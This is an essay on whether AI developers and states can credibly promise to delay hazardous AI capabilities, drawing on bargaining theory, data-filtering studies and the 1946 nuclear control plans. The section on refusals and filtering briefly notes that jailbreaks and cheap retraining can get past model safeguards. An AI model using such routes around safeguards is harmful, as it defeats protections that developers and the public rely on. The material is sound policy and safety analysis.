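# Whether AI developers and states can credibly put economic benefits ahead of hazardous capabilities

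## What it means to put benefits first, and why such promises are hard to believe

Sequencing means deliberately introducing some capabilities or uses of a technology before others. In artificial intelligence (AI), the usual proposal is to give people benefits such as medical research, tutoring and cheaper software now, and to hold back the most hazardous capabilities until safeguards for them exist. A hazardous capability is an ability of an AI system that could cause large-scale harm, through misuse or because people lose control of the system. Examples include the ability to carry out cyberattacks on its own and the ability to build its own successor. These capabilities tend to appear first in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which only a handful of companies can afford to build.

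A benefits-first plan is therefore a promise by those companies, or by their governments, to wait. The promise is easy to make while nobody has the capability, but harder to keep once it is within reach and a rival may be about to develop it first. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem. Nobody believes the promise because everyone can foresee that whoever made it may not find it worth keeping when the time comes.

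### Sequencing and its neighbours

A pause halts the development of more capable models for a fixed time or until some condition holds. Pacing slows the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up. Both change how fast capabilities arrive, while sequencing changes their order. If a company stopped all work for six months and then resumed the same programme, everything would arrive in the same order, six months late. If it kept improving its biology tools at full speed but did not develop offensive hacking capabilities, it would be sequencing without pausing. Real plans often combine pausing and sequencing, for instance by halting new models while existing ones stay in use.

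Restricted release is a different approach, in which the developer gives a finished model only to chosen users, perhaps security firms that can repair software before attackers get the same tool. The hazardous capability already exists, and the developer decides who gets it first.

All of these draw on an older and broader idea, differential technological development. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2002 (Nielsen, 2024, *Notes on Differential Technological Development*). Bostrom thought it probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because people would get around bans. But he thought people could affect how fast technologies arrive, and possibly in what order, so they should slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For example, a vaccine should arrive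 before the engineered virus it protects against. The helpful technology might make the dangerous one safer, protect people against it, or replace it, as low-emission power can replace coal.

That idea covers whole technologies and societies. Sequencing in AI is narrower but in one way harder, because the same model may produce both the benefit and the hazard, and whoever sets the order would often profit from breaking it.

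Even the broad version is less clear than it sounds, because well-informed people classify some technologies in opposite ways. Nielsen gives several examples. A missile shield defends a country, but it also makes it safer for that country to strike first. Some people tell him that brain-computer interfaces are obviously defensive, and others tell him they are obviously offensive. Bostrom himself recommended in his 2002 paper getting superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) early, partly because it would help against the dangers of nanotechnology, and Nielsen suspects that few people today would agree. Nielsen concludes that independent people need to regularly re-evaluate what counts as helpful. That seems right, but it makes promises harder to rely on. A list of hazardous capabilities written this year may really be out of date in two years, so a developer who wants to escape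 its promise will have a reasonable argument for rewriting the list.

### Three things a developer can delay

A company can delay a capability at any of three stages. It can delay building the capability by holding off the training (the process that builds or improves a model) that would produce it. It can delay internal use by not using the finished model for its own research and code. It can delay access by keeping customers and the public from running the model.

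The difference matters because a company can truthfully announce that it is withholding a dangerous model while its engineers use that model every day to build the next one. Delaying access mostly protects against misuse by customers. Thieves can still steal an unreleased model, and the model can still escape its developer's control.

Outsiders can also observe some of these activities more easily than others. They notice at once when a company starts selling a model, and they may be able to detect a very large training run from its compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity it uses. A company's internal use of a finished model is much harder to detect. Giving up that use would slow the company's research, which in a race may hurt it more than the sales it would lose by withholding access.

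### The commitment problem

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the classic account of binding oneself. Schelling, an economist, imagined a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe that he will not go above $16,000. Merely saying so proves nothing, so he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so his claim has become true. Limiting his own options has strengthened his bargaining position. Schelling later recalled, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that he had the idea in graduate school and then saw it at work continually during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations before he wrote the essay.

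Promises need the same device. Textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges, and it is useful because lenders are more willing to lend to a company they can sue. Schelling's harsher example is a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go. The prisoner would gladly promise not to inform on him, but they may fail to reach the deal they both want because the prisoner, once free, has no reason to stay silent. *Credible Commitments*, a text on bargaining, also notes that a threat burdens its maker when it fails to change the other side's behaviour, while a promise does so when it succeeds. If a developer or state promises to hold back and this persuades a rival to hold back too, it must then bear the burden of keeping its promise.

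*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that even a well-meaning, far-sighted government can make promises that people have good reason not to believe. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses on a certain flood plain, so the government announces that it will build no dams there. People know that once the houses stand, protecting them will be the best thing to do, so they build anyway, and the government then builds the dams. Patents raise the same problem, because a government wants to promise inventors a monopoly but would do better to let everyone copy the invention once it exists.

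In period one, people make a choice based partly on what they expect the policy to be in period two. By period two that choice has been made, so a government that does whatever is best from then on ignores how expectations of its policy influenced that choice. Economists call the result time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott are explicit that even a policymaker who takes the entire future into account ends up with a worse outcome this way than a fixed rule would have given.

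The flood plain problem could also arise in AI. Suppose a government sincerely promises not to allow some capability until safeguards exist. Investors doubt the promise and pay for the data centres anyway. A few years later, jobs and pension funds depend on those data centres, so letting them run looks like the sensible choice, and the government does so, as the investors expected.

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon applied the problem to states, which have no court above them. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, he asked why rational states ever fight when war is costly and some peaceful split would leave both better off. One of his answers is that a party that will be stronger later cannot bind itself now to keep a deal. In a simple case of his model, two states divide something worth 1 a year, and each values a payoff next year at nine tenths of the same payoff this year.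 A war would cost each state 1, and the winner would keep everything for good, which is worth 10. State A has a 40% chance of winning a war now, but an 80% chance from next year on.

If B fights now, it expects 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. If B waits, A can offer it at most this year's whole prize, worth 1. From next year A is strong enough to demand 0.9 a year, leaving B 0.1 a year, which is worth 0.9 today. Waiting therefore brings B at most 1.9, so B fights. Both would do better under a deal that gave B 0.55 every year. That deal would be worth 5.5 to B and 4.5 to A, which expects only 3 from the war. Although neither side has misjudged the other or hidden anything, the deal fails because B knows today that A would have every reason to reopen it next year.

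Fearon also considers cases in which the thing under negotiation is itself a source of strength. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union, largely because the Finns feared Stalin would use them to press for more. A lead in AI resembles those islands. If the leader waits and the follower does not, the follower gains ground and a stronger position in every later negotiation. Powell (2006) later argued that Fearon's different commitment problems share the same basic mechanism. *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War* applies Fearon's argument to states racing for advanced AI, and claims that the commitment problem contributes to a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

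### When a promise is worth keeping

The theory reduces to a comparison that anyone can do. A promise to wait is believable when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the promise.

Suppose a company would gain 10 billion dollars by training a model that it has promised not to train, and would lose 15 billion if others found out. It would then expect to lose money by cheating only if the chance of detection exceeded 10/15, or two thirds. If inspectors would catch it half the time, the expected loss is 7.5 billion and cheating pays, but if they would catch it four times in five, the expected loss rises to 12 billion and the company does better to keep its promise.

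The gain from breaking the promise changes over time. If the capability is worth 4 billion when the company signs, a 27% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the capability is worth 14 billion two years later, the chance must be 93%, even though the wording of the promise and the character of the people who made it have not changed. And if the largest possible penalty is 8 billion, no inspection can deter a company that stands to gain 10 billion, because it would come out ahead even if it were certain to be caught.

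Losing future business can serve as the penalty instead of a fine. Schelling observed that many agreements hold only because the parties expect future bargains, which depend on trust and are worth more than the immediate gain from cheating. A company that earns 1.5 billion a year from a government that would drop it after a breach has about 15 billion at stake over ten years. The required chance of detection also depends on whether the company keeps what it gained by cheating. The calculation above assumes that it does. If a court would order it to destroy the model, a company caught cheating would lose 15 billion and gain nothing, and the required chance would fall from two thirds to two fifths.

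All of this assumes that somebody can still impose the penalty. Suppose the forbidden model would give the company, or the country behind it, such a large lead that others would have only an even chance of enforcing the penalty. Then the expected loss is 7.5 billion even if detection is certain, and breaking the promise is profitable although everybody will know. If the lead is so large that nobody can punish its holder, the expected loss is zero whatever the inspectors find.

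Repeated dealing does not help here either. It usually deters cheating because the victim can refuse to cooperate next time. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both prefer peace to a gunfight, but each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. A gunslinger who has been killed cannot punish the other, so it makes no difference how long the two expect to live in the same town.

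Fearon doubted that this extreme case occurs often. European leaders in July 1914 apparently held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, but he did not find them reasoning that it made every peace impossible. He thought it more plausible that such advantages narrow the range of workable deals and make other disputes more dangerous. For AI the question is open. Courts, customers and other states might well still be able to constrain whoever holds a lead of some months in frontier models. But the credibility of the promise depends on what the parties believe about the lead, because a developer who wrongly thinks it would be decisive is as tempted to break the promise as one who is right.

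### Ways of making a promise believable

The surest way to make a promise believable is to give up the means of breaking it. In Schelling's example, two countries that want to agree not to use an island for military purposes may have to destroy the island's usefulness. In AI, developers and states could dismantle chips or never buy them. This works, but it sacrifices economic benefits, because the same chips that would train a forbidden model also run the useful ones. Even so, in Fearon's model, a rising state has a reason to limit the sources of its new strength if that saves it from an attack.

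A promiser can instead stake something of value. States once exchanged hostages, and a company could deposit money that it would lose if it broke its promise. Reputation is the easiest stake to offer, and it is mostly what companies offer in their if-then commitments (promises to stop if a model shows a stated danger). Schelling points out that reputation is at stake only if the public knows both what was promised and what happened afterwards. He also warns that someone who bets with a third party that they will keep a promise is bound only as long as the third party refuses to release them from the bet. A company that can amend its safety policy by a vote of its own board can release itself.

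Outside inspection makes a broken promise more likely to be detected, while law raises the penalty for breaking it and takes the decision away from those tempted to do so. But law can also obstruct such promises. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, points out that American antitrust law might condemn a detailed agreement among competitors about when each will bring products to market, which is roughly what a joint pause is.

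Finally, parties can practice reciprocal restraint, in which each holds back because the other does. Parties are tempted to break a promise partly because they fear that others will break theirs, so a rival's visible restraint makes breaking it less attractive. Schelling recommends small steps. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does, whoever goes second is tempted to keep the money. If they each divide the million into many small gifts and take turns, neither ever risks more than one gift. Because the method requires something the parties can divide, it suits month-by-month limits on computing power much better than a single training run that might decide the race.

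If nobody can undo a promise, nobody can correct it either, and with a technology this uncertain, some corrections will be made in good faith. Imperfect promises can also be useful. Nielsen defends leaky bans by comparing them to the locks on his house, which are worth having even though they would not stop a determined burglar. He thinks it plausible that public opposition stopped or long delayed certain kinds of nuclear technology without a direct ban, by making them too costly to develop. If he is right, society partly determines a technology's commercial potential, and therefore how much anyone would gain by breaking a promise.

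### Five tests

Whether a promise to delay is credible depends on the same five factors for a nuclear treaty, a laboratory rule and a company's pledge.

1. Separability is the degree to which people can have the benefits of a technology without its hazardous capabilities. Where it is low, waiting for safeguards means going without the benefits as well, and the temptation to stop waiting grows accordingly.

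2. The incentive when the promise falls due is the comparison above, made with the gain and the penalty of that later day. Enthusiasm at the signing ceremony is weak evidence about it.

3. Observability asks whether others can see the trigger, the event that makes the restraint take effect, and whether they have some means of verification, a way to check that the promiser is keeping its word. Schelling noted that a bargain may have to refer to something observable that is not its real object, as when a firm pays a salesman for sales because it cannot measure effort. An agreement about AI may have to count chips even though it is not chips that people fear. Vague terms help the promiser, since an audience that cannot say exactly what compliance would look like cannot say that it has ended.

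4. Timely response concerns breakout, a secret or sudden advance by a party that had agreed to hold back. The response window is the time in which others can still answer a breakout before it gives a decisive advantage. *AI Breakout Time*, a 2026 proposal for an enforceable pause, takes as its model the nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep that country at least a year away from a bomb. Inspectors who are certain to discover a secret training run, but only after the window has closed, have not protected anybody.

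5. The end condition is the rule that says when the delay is over and who decides it. The AI company Anthropic, which Lawfare quotes, holds that a credible pause has to specify what lifts it and who adjudicates, as well as what triggers it. Writing such a rule is harder than asking for one. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed existing international agreements and found it still unclear which conditions should decide when limits on AI development relax. If the promiser alone judges whether the safeguards are good enough, it can declare them good enough on the day that waiting starts to hurt. If the condition is one that nobody could ever meet, the delay is really a permanent ban, and the parties will look for a way out of it long before any safeguards exist.

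## Whether the benefits can be separated from the hazards, and what waiting costs

The argument for putting benefits first has three premises. AI systems below the hazardous level must offer large gains, developers must be able to withhold the hazardous capabilities without losing those gains, and the extra time must lower the risk enough to outweigh the harm from delay.

### What existing models could still deliver

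Only 22% of American firms were using AI in July 2026, according to the US Census Bureau. An August 2026 survey by McKinsey, a consulting firm, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap in software. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. If reviewing, testing or finding users is holding companies back, they could gain a lot during a pause by reorganising around the models they already have.

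Medicine may be similar. *Preparing for Launch*, an essay by Fist, Burga and Hwang for the Institute for Progress, an American policy institute, cites the health grantmaker Jacob Trefethen's list of medical technologies that are feasible but will probably not exist within five years. The list includes malaria vaccines and a tuberculosis vaccine for adults, and together the technologies would save about 3.6 million lives a year. The essay attributes the delay to slow drug approval, inaccessible scientific data, and grants that take up to 20 months to arrive. A more capable model would not remove any of these obstacles by itself.

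Revenue growth points the other way. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from 6 billion dollars in 2024 to over 20 billion in 2025, and The Business Times reported in August 2026 that it had passed 40 billion. Stronger models kept arriving during this period. Customers may have paid more because the newer models could do work that older ones could not, in which case a freeze in 2024 would have sacrificed substantial benefits. They may also have been slowly learning to use the models they already had. Because both happened at once, the revenue totals cannot show how much each contributed. Either way, revenue affects whether a company keeps its promise to wait, because the company will consider what its next model could earn and give little weight to the lives others could save with the existing one.

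### Why coding skill is also hacking skill

To fix a security flaw, a programmer has to find it, work out what it would let an intruder do, and often write a short program to prove that it can be exploited. An attacker does the same work but doesn't fix the flaw, so a model that is good at defense has learned most of the skills needed for attack. Fist and colleagues point out that coding agents that raise productivity across the economy could also search continuously for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. They also describe how Google's Big Sleep agent found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers knew about and might soon have exploited. If Google had withheld that ability for safety reasons, the attackers would have kept their advantage.

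Deleting hacking manuals from a model's training data would probably not do much to limit its hacking ability, because so much of the skill comes from understanding ordinary software. Filtering would probably also do little to limit a model's ability to build its own successor, since AI research consists largely of programming and running experiments. It looks more promising in biology, because someone who wants to make a pathogen more dangerous needs particular facts from a small part of the scientific literature, and most chatbot users never need those facts.

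### Refusals, filters and narrow systems

Developers usually withhold a capability by training a model to refuse certain requests, or by running classifiers, which are separate programs that scan questions and answers and block the dangerous ones. For instance, OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra as a programmer, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. The model still has the ability, though. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) explains that users can get around refusals with cleverly worded prompts called jailbreaks, and that they have also found ways past classifiers that take little effort.

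Neither method works against someone who has the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. That person can run the model without the classifier and can train it further until it stops refusing. This matters most for open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, but someone who stole a closed model's weights could do the same.

Filtering works at an earlier stage, by removing hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The best-known test, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from scratch on 550 billion tokens (fragments of text). The researchers used another model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on biology with possible weapons uses, and treated any training document containing at least two of those terms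 as suspect. Their strict filter removed every suspect document, about 8.4% of the main training set. A milder version used a classifier to recheck the suspect documents in the final phase of training, and restored nearly half of them. Filtering with the classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training.

O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on questions about biological threats. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, so they dropped the questions whose answers other models could guess without reading the question. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the alternatives side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no loss of general knowledge.

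O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the missing kind of text. The models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps, over ten times as long as the best safeguards that developers add after training. Even so, an attack may not cost much. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run costs about 50 dollars if the attacker already has suitable text. Getting the text may be harder. O'Brien and colleagues note that the documents and test questions they used cost over 200,000 dollars to make, and those were deliberately fairly harmless.

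A filtered model can still use hazardous information it is given. When the researchers gave their filtered models the abstract of a relevant paper, the models answered well, so an agent that can search the web may recover much of what the filter removed. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, stopped the models from using the supplied text. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

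O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, such as facts about viruses, but not for general tendencies, such as a willingness to go along with harmful requests. If they are right, filtering is poorly suited to keeping models from learning to hack or do AI research autonomously. Their models were also small and fairly weak, and answering multiple-choice questions about biology is quite different from making a weapon.

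Filtering seems to work better as models grow. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only about a thirtyfold cut in compute. The token-filtered model scored around chance on medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. But the choice of stand-in also illustrates how filtering can remove benefits, because medicine is one of the main benefits people want from AI.

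The benefits lost by filtering training data depend on how broad the filter is. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares a filter that removes only Wikipedia's biology articles with a stricter one that also removes medicine, chemistry and the environment. The narrow filter misses biology in related articles, while the strict one removes useful knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that filtering very large datasets is expensive and prone to error. *Beyond Data Filtering* instead proposes training a model so that the hazardous knowledge collects in particular parameters, which the developer then deletes. One training run could produce both a complete model, restricted to trusted users, and a reduced one for everybody else.

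Narrow systems go further by leaving out nearly all data from outside their field. A model trained only on protein sequences cannot write a phishing email, and it has no hacking ability for anyone to unlock. It could still help someone design new pathogens, however. Maiwald and colleagues therefore trained protein models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the training data. From the smallest size to the largest, the models trained without viral proteins improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much for viral proteins.

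That is good separation on average. But most of the loss came from a single family, the retroviruses, and predictions for the family that includes influenza hardly changed. Retraining on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for at most about 80 dollars. The loss would also affect researchers trying to predict how a virus will mutate so that they can design a vaccine.

Some people want to apply the same idea to AI as a whole. In 2025, Anthony Aguirre proposed giving up on systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and building "tool AI" instead. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, discusses the proposal in his 2026 essay on restraint. He agrees that less autonomous systems could deliver many of the same benefits, but he expects the trade-offs to be worse than supporters of such plans hope. That seems likely, since a company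 that wants AI to run a whole project needs a system that combines all three properties.

None of these methods restrains the developer much, because it always has the weights, and a company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford to add the missing data later. The methods can therefore reduce what is lost by waiting in the case of some biological hazards, but they don't make the developer's promise binding.

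### Changing the order by speeding up defence

Fist and colleagues propose a form of differential technological development that would change the order of AI advances, mainly by speeding up useful ones. They argue that AI progress is path-dependent, meaning that what people build first affects what comes later and how much harm it does. AI improves fastest in fields with plentiful data, answers that are quick to check and few physical obstacles. A government can therefore bring a useful capability forward by supplying what its field lacks, for example by releasing scientific datasets or paying for research into medicines that nobody can patent.

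Their precedents include Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that combined public money with faster regulation and produced a Covid vaccine in nine months, more than ten times the usual speed. They think acceleration may be enough in cybersecurity, because defenders can adopt new tools as quickly as attackers can. But a pandemic could spread faster than anyone could distribute vaccines or install germ-killing lamps, so they would also restrict some biological capabilities, for instance by having companies that make DNA to order screen orders and customers.

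This avoids much of the commitment problem, because a government can pay for defences without any company having to give up a profitable model. But it does not restrict hazardous capabilities, so it works only if the defences are ready in time. Fist and colleagues concede that no law of economics or computer science guarantees that defence will keep pace with offence, and they expect slow government purchasing to delay the repair of critical software. They hope for an "adaptation buffer", a period between the first signs of a new capability and its wide availability, in which to build defences. A developer that delayed a release would lengthen that period, so the two approaches complement each other.

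### What a year of waiting costs

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that a superintelligence that worked as intended could stop people ageing. He counts only the interests of people alive now.

In his simplest model, people have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, which is roughly what they could expect if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, then launching gives more expected years of life whenever

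(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%.

He then lets people choose the date. The risk of extinction starts at p, and safety work reduces it at a constant rate r, so that after t years it is p × e^(−rt). Until the launch, people die at a yearly rate of m₀ = 1/40, or 2.5%. After a successful launch the rate is m₁ = 1/1,400. Expected years of life are highest with a launch after

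t* = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

years, or at once if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. In words, another year's wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than roughly 2.5 percentage points times the chance that a launch today would succeed.

If the starting risk is 50% and safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, under the formula it is best to launch immediately, because waiting reduces the risk so little. If safety work removes 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. At 50% a year the best wait falls to 3.9 years, and at 90% to 1.7 years, because most of the risk is soon removed. Bostrom also tries versions in which people care less about the distant future, dislike gambling with their lives or expect a much better life after the launch. These change the dates but not the general pattern that long waits make sense only when the starting risk is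 very high and safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow.

Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5% is too high. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which is 0.75%, and Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day gives nearly the same result. The 2.5% comes from spreading everyone's death evenly over an average of 40 remaining years, but most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now. Carlsmith's 0.75% is the better figure for a delay of a few years.

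With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives an optimal wait of eight months. With the corrected death rate of 0.75%, it gives more than eleven years. That is too long, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but the correction still lengthens the wait from months to years.

Carlsmith and Bostrom disagree more about whose interests to count. Carlsmith considers ignoring future generations a glaring moral omission. For them, the main harm from delay is the chance that something else, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation in the meantime. He puts that chance at about 0.1% a year. Weighing both harms of delay, he concludes that another year is worth waiting if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Bostrom leaves future generations to later work, so his results do not address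 this argument.

Both think that the speed of safety progress matters more than the size of the risk alone. Carlsmith criticises advocates of restraint who would pause over a 1% risk no matter how slowly it was falling, or who would demand something like a formal proof of safety before resuming. He thinks the reduction he asks for would be quite easy to achieve, at least for some years, but this is a judgement, since nobody has measured the risk or how fast it falls.

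Better use of existing AI could also lower death rates. Fewer people would then die during a delay, and both authors accept that this would justify a longer one. Bostrom doubts that death rates would fall quickly, because new medicines need long trials. He thinks it more likely that systems just short of superintelligence would make the wait more dangerous, for instance by helping more people to make biological weapons.

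### When to wait, and for how long

In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because they can then study that system and use it in their research. He assumes that progress slows after a year or so, once the easy discoveries have been made. The best plan is then often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching that point quickly, sometimes faster than would have happened anyway, and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment.

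This advice is awkward for anyone who has to rely on a promise to pause, because it puts the pause at the moment when breaking it would bring the largest gain. Bostrom says that any lead the front-runner has amounts to a few months. He likes the idea of a leader using up its own lead on safety, partly because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He is warier of government bans, which could drive the work into secret or military programmes. He also worries that a pause might never end, because people may decide at each launch date that it is still too soon. They would then be breaking a promise to resume, which is time inconsistency in the opposite direction.

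Carlsmith would rather have developers show at every stage that the next step is safe before they take it. He also thinks the incentives may discourage restraint less than people assume. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival races, you have reason to race too. But if the rival holds back, racing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, so you may well prefer to hold back. Each side would then keep its promise without the threat of a penalty, as long as it believed the other was doing the same. But a leader who thinks the danger is imaginary would still race.

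Even a sincere agreement might not last long. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, because researchers keep finding better algorithms. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute would take a little over two years to catch up with a leader that stood still, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. A pause might slow this research, although AI that does research could speed it up. Inspectors can find large data centres far more easily than new algorithms, and a search thorough enough to find the algorithms would need frightening surveillance powers. So he expects that a pause of a few years is feasible but that one of several decades would be very hard to sustain.

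Deciding when to resume would be difficult too. Within one country, a regulator can examine a company's evidence of safety without passing its secrets to competitors. The United States and China have no regulator that both would trust, so to prove that a model is safe, one country might have to give the other the methods for building it. They could agree to stop without a procedure for resuming, but Carlsmith suspects that governments would be less likely to sign such an agreement.

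## Nuclear energy after 1945: peaceful use in exchange for restraint

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, but many countries hoped to use nuclear energy for electricity, medicine and research. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) say the question in those years was whether governments could prevent destructive uses and an arms race while sharing the benefits broadly. American officials first proposed sharing the technology under a new system of international control. When that proposal failed, they began exporting reactors in return for promises of peaceful use, before adequate controls were in place.

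### Drawing a line between safe and dangerous work

In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, chaired the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied much of the thinking. Their plan is usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, unanimously concluded that promises not to make bombs, checked by inspectors, would not be a sufficient safeguard. A reactor that generates power can also make plutonium for bombs, so much of the work is the same for both purposes, and only the owner's good faith keeps it peaceful. One uranium enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Capable scientists would not want such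 a dreary job, and an agency that only inspected would soon fall behind the technology and struggle to find factories that used methods its staff didn't know.

The consultants therefore proposed to separate dangerous activities from the rest. They called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw materials, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality, and turning these into a weapon. An international Atomic Development Authority would own and run everything in that category, including uranium mines, enrichment plants, plutonium-producing reactors and research on explosives. Countries and companies could do the rest under licence. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors, and generate power in reactors that burned "denatured" fuel, which was mixed with another form of the same element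 to make it hard to use in a bomb.

This division would have made violations unusually easy to observe. Inspectors would not need to determine anyone's intentions, because if only the Authority may mine uranium, a mine run by anyone else is a violation, whatever its owner plans to do with the ore. The consultants also thought the search for illicit mines would be manageable, because no chain reaction is possible without uranium and rich deposits occur only under special geological conditions.

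The separation between safe and dangerous activities was weaker. Safe reactors needed fuel that only dangerous plants could make, and the consultants estimated that each kilowatt generated in a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt in a dangerous one. So about half of all nuclear power would have to remain an international monopoly. The consultants also expected the boundary between safe and dangerous activities to move as the science advanced, and wanted the Authority to keep revising it.

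Denaturing soon proved less protective than newspaper readers had assumed. Twelve scientists connected with the bomb project explained why in a Department of State press release on *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). A country that wanted to remove the denaturant would need one to three years to build the plants and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, but a country that already had the plants would need only months. For some materials, denaturing made a bomb much less effective but still possible. The scientists still thought the method would help as part of a larger system. The case for it weakened in 1977, when the American government disclosed that it had exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962.

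### A year's warning

The Authority would have no army able to protect its plants from the countries that hosted them. Barnard and colleagues accepted this and proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles around the world so that no country would have many more than its rivals. If a government seized the plants on its territory, other countries would have clear warning and a year or more to respond before that government could make enough bombs to influence a war.

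Other states would respond mainly by seizing the plants on their own territory and making bombs too. The consultants were fairly open about this, and told American readers that the warning would give the United States time to prepare for atomic war. Their plan therefore relied on deterrence. A state would gain little by breaking out, because the others could do the same a few weeks later.

The length of the response window was uncertain. The financier Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman chose to present the American proposal at the United Nations, told delegates in *The Baruch Plan* (1946) that a country might make a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, and perhaps much sooner if it had prepared in secret. Baruch wanted penalties to take effect quickly. The United Nations Charter allowed punishment only if the five great powers agreed, so he insisted that no country should be able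 to use its veto to protect a violator. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Acheson's consultants had deliberately said nothing about enforcement because they did not want to seem to mistrust the Soviet Union.

### Who disarms first

In his speech of 14 June 1946, Baruch kept the Authority but made the order of events explicit. Countries would first agree on an adequate system of control, with penalties, and get it working effectively. The United States would then stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, and the Authority would have full information on how to produce atomic energy.

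Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. His draft treaty, which he quoted again at the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), would have banned the production and use of atomic weapons and required every state to destroy its stocks within three months. States would have had six months to pass laws punishing violators. They would have waited until the ban took effect to consider how to check that everyone was obeying it.

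If the Soviet Union had accepted Baruch's sequence, foreign geologists would have surveyed its territory, the Authority would have taken over its uranium, and it would have had to give up its bomb project. The United States would still have had bombs, plants and trained staff, and the controls would not have counted as adequate until it agreed that they were. If the United States had kept finding faults in them, the Soviet Union could have done little except withdraw, in a weaker position than when it joined. Acheson's committee had pointed out that the plan did not oblige the United States to stop making bombs when the Authority began operating. The American government would choose the date later, based on its own security.

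The Acheson-Lilienthal Report assured Americans that the United States would still be ahead in atomic weapons if the plan for international control collapsed at any point during the transition. This was a sensible assurance to give the Senate, but it also gave Stalin a good reason to reject the plan.

Gromyko's order of steps had the same defect, but put the risk on the United States. The United States would have had to give up its bombs within three months, at a time when it had sent most of its soldiers home and feared the Soviet army in Europe. It would then have had to ask the Soviet Union to admit inspectors. The Soviet government had a secret bomb project and would have had a veto over any punishment, so it would have had little reason to let them in. Baruch objected in December 1946 that a ban by itself could neither ensure peaceful use nor protect countries that obeyed it (Wilson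 Center, 1946). Gromyko replied in 1948 that people could raise the same objection to any treaty, since any state might break one. But most treaties do not require a country to destroy its strongest weapon before it can check whether the other side is complying.

Fearon's argument about shifting power applies to both proposals. The side that took the first step would have strengthened the other, which could not have bound itself to take the second step.

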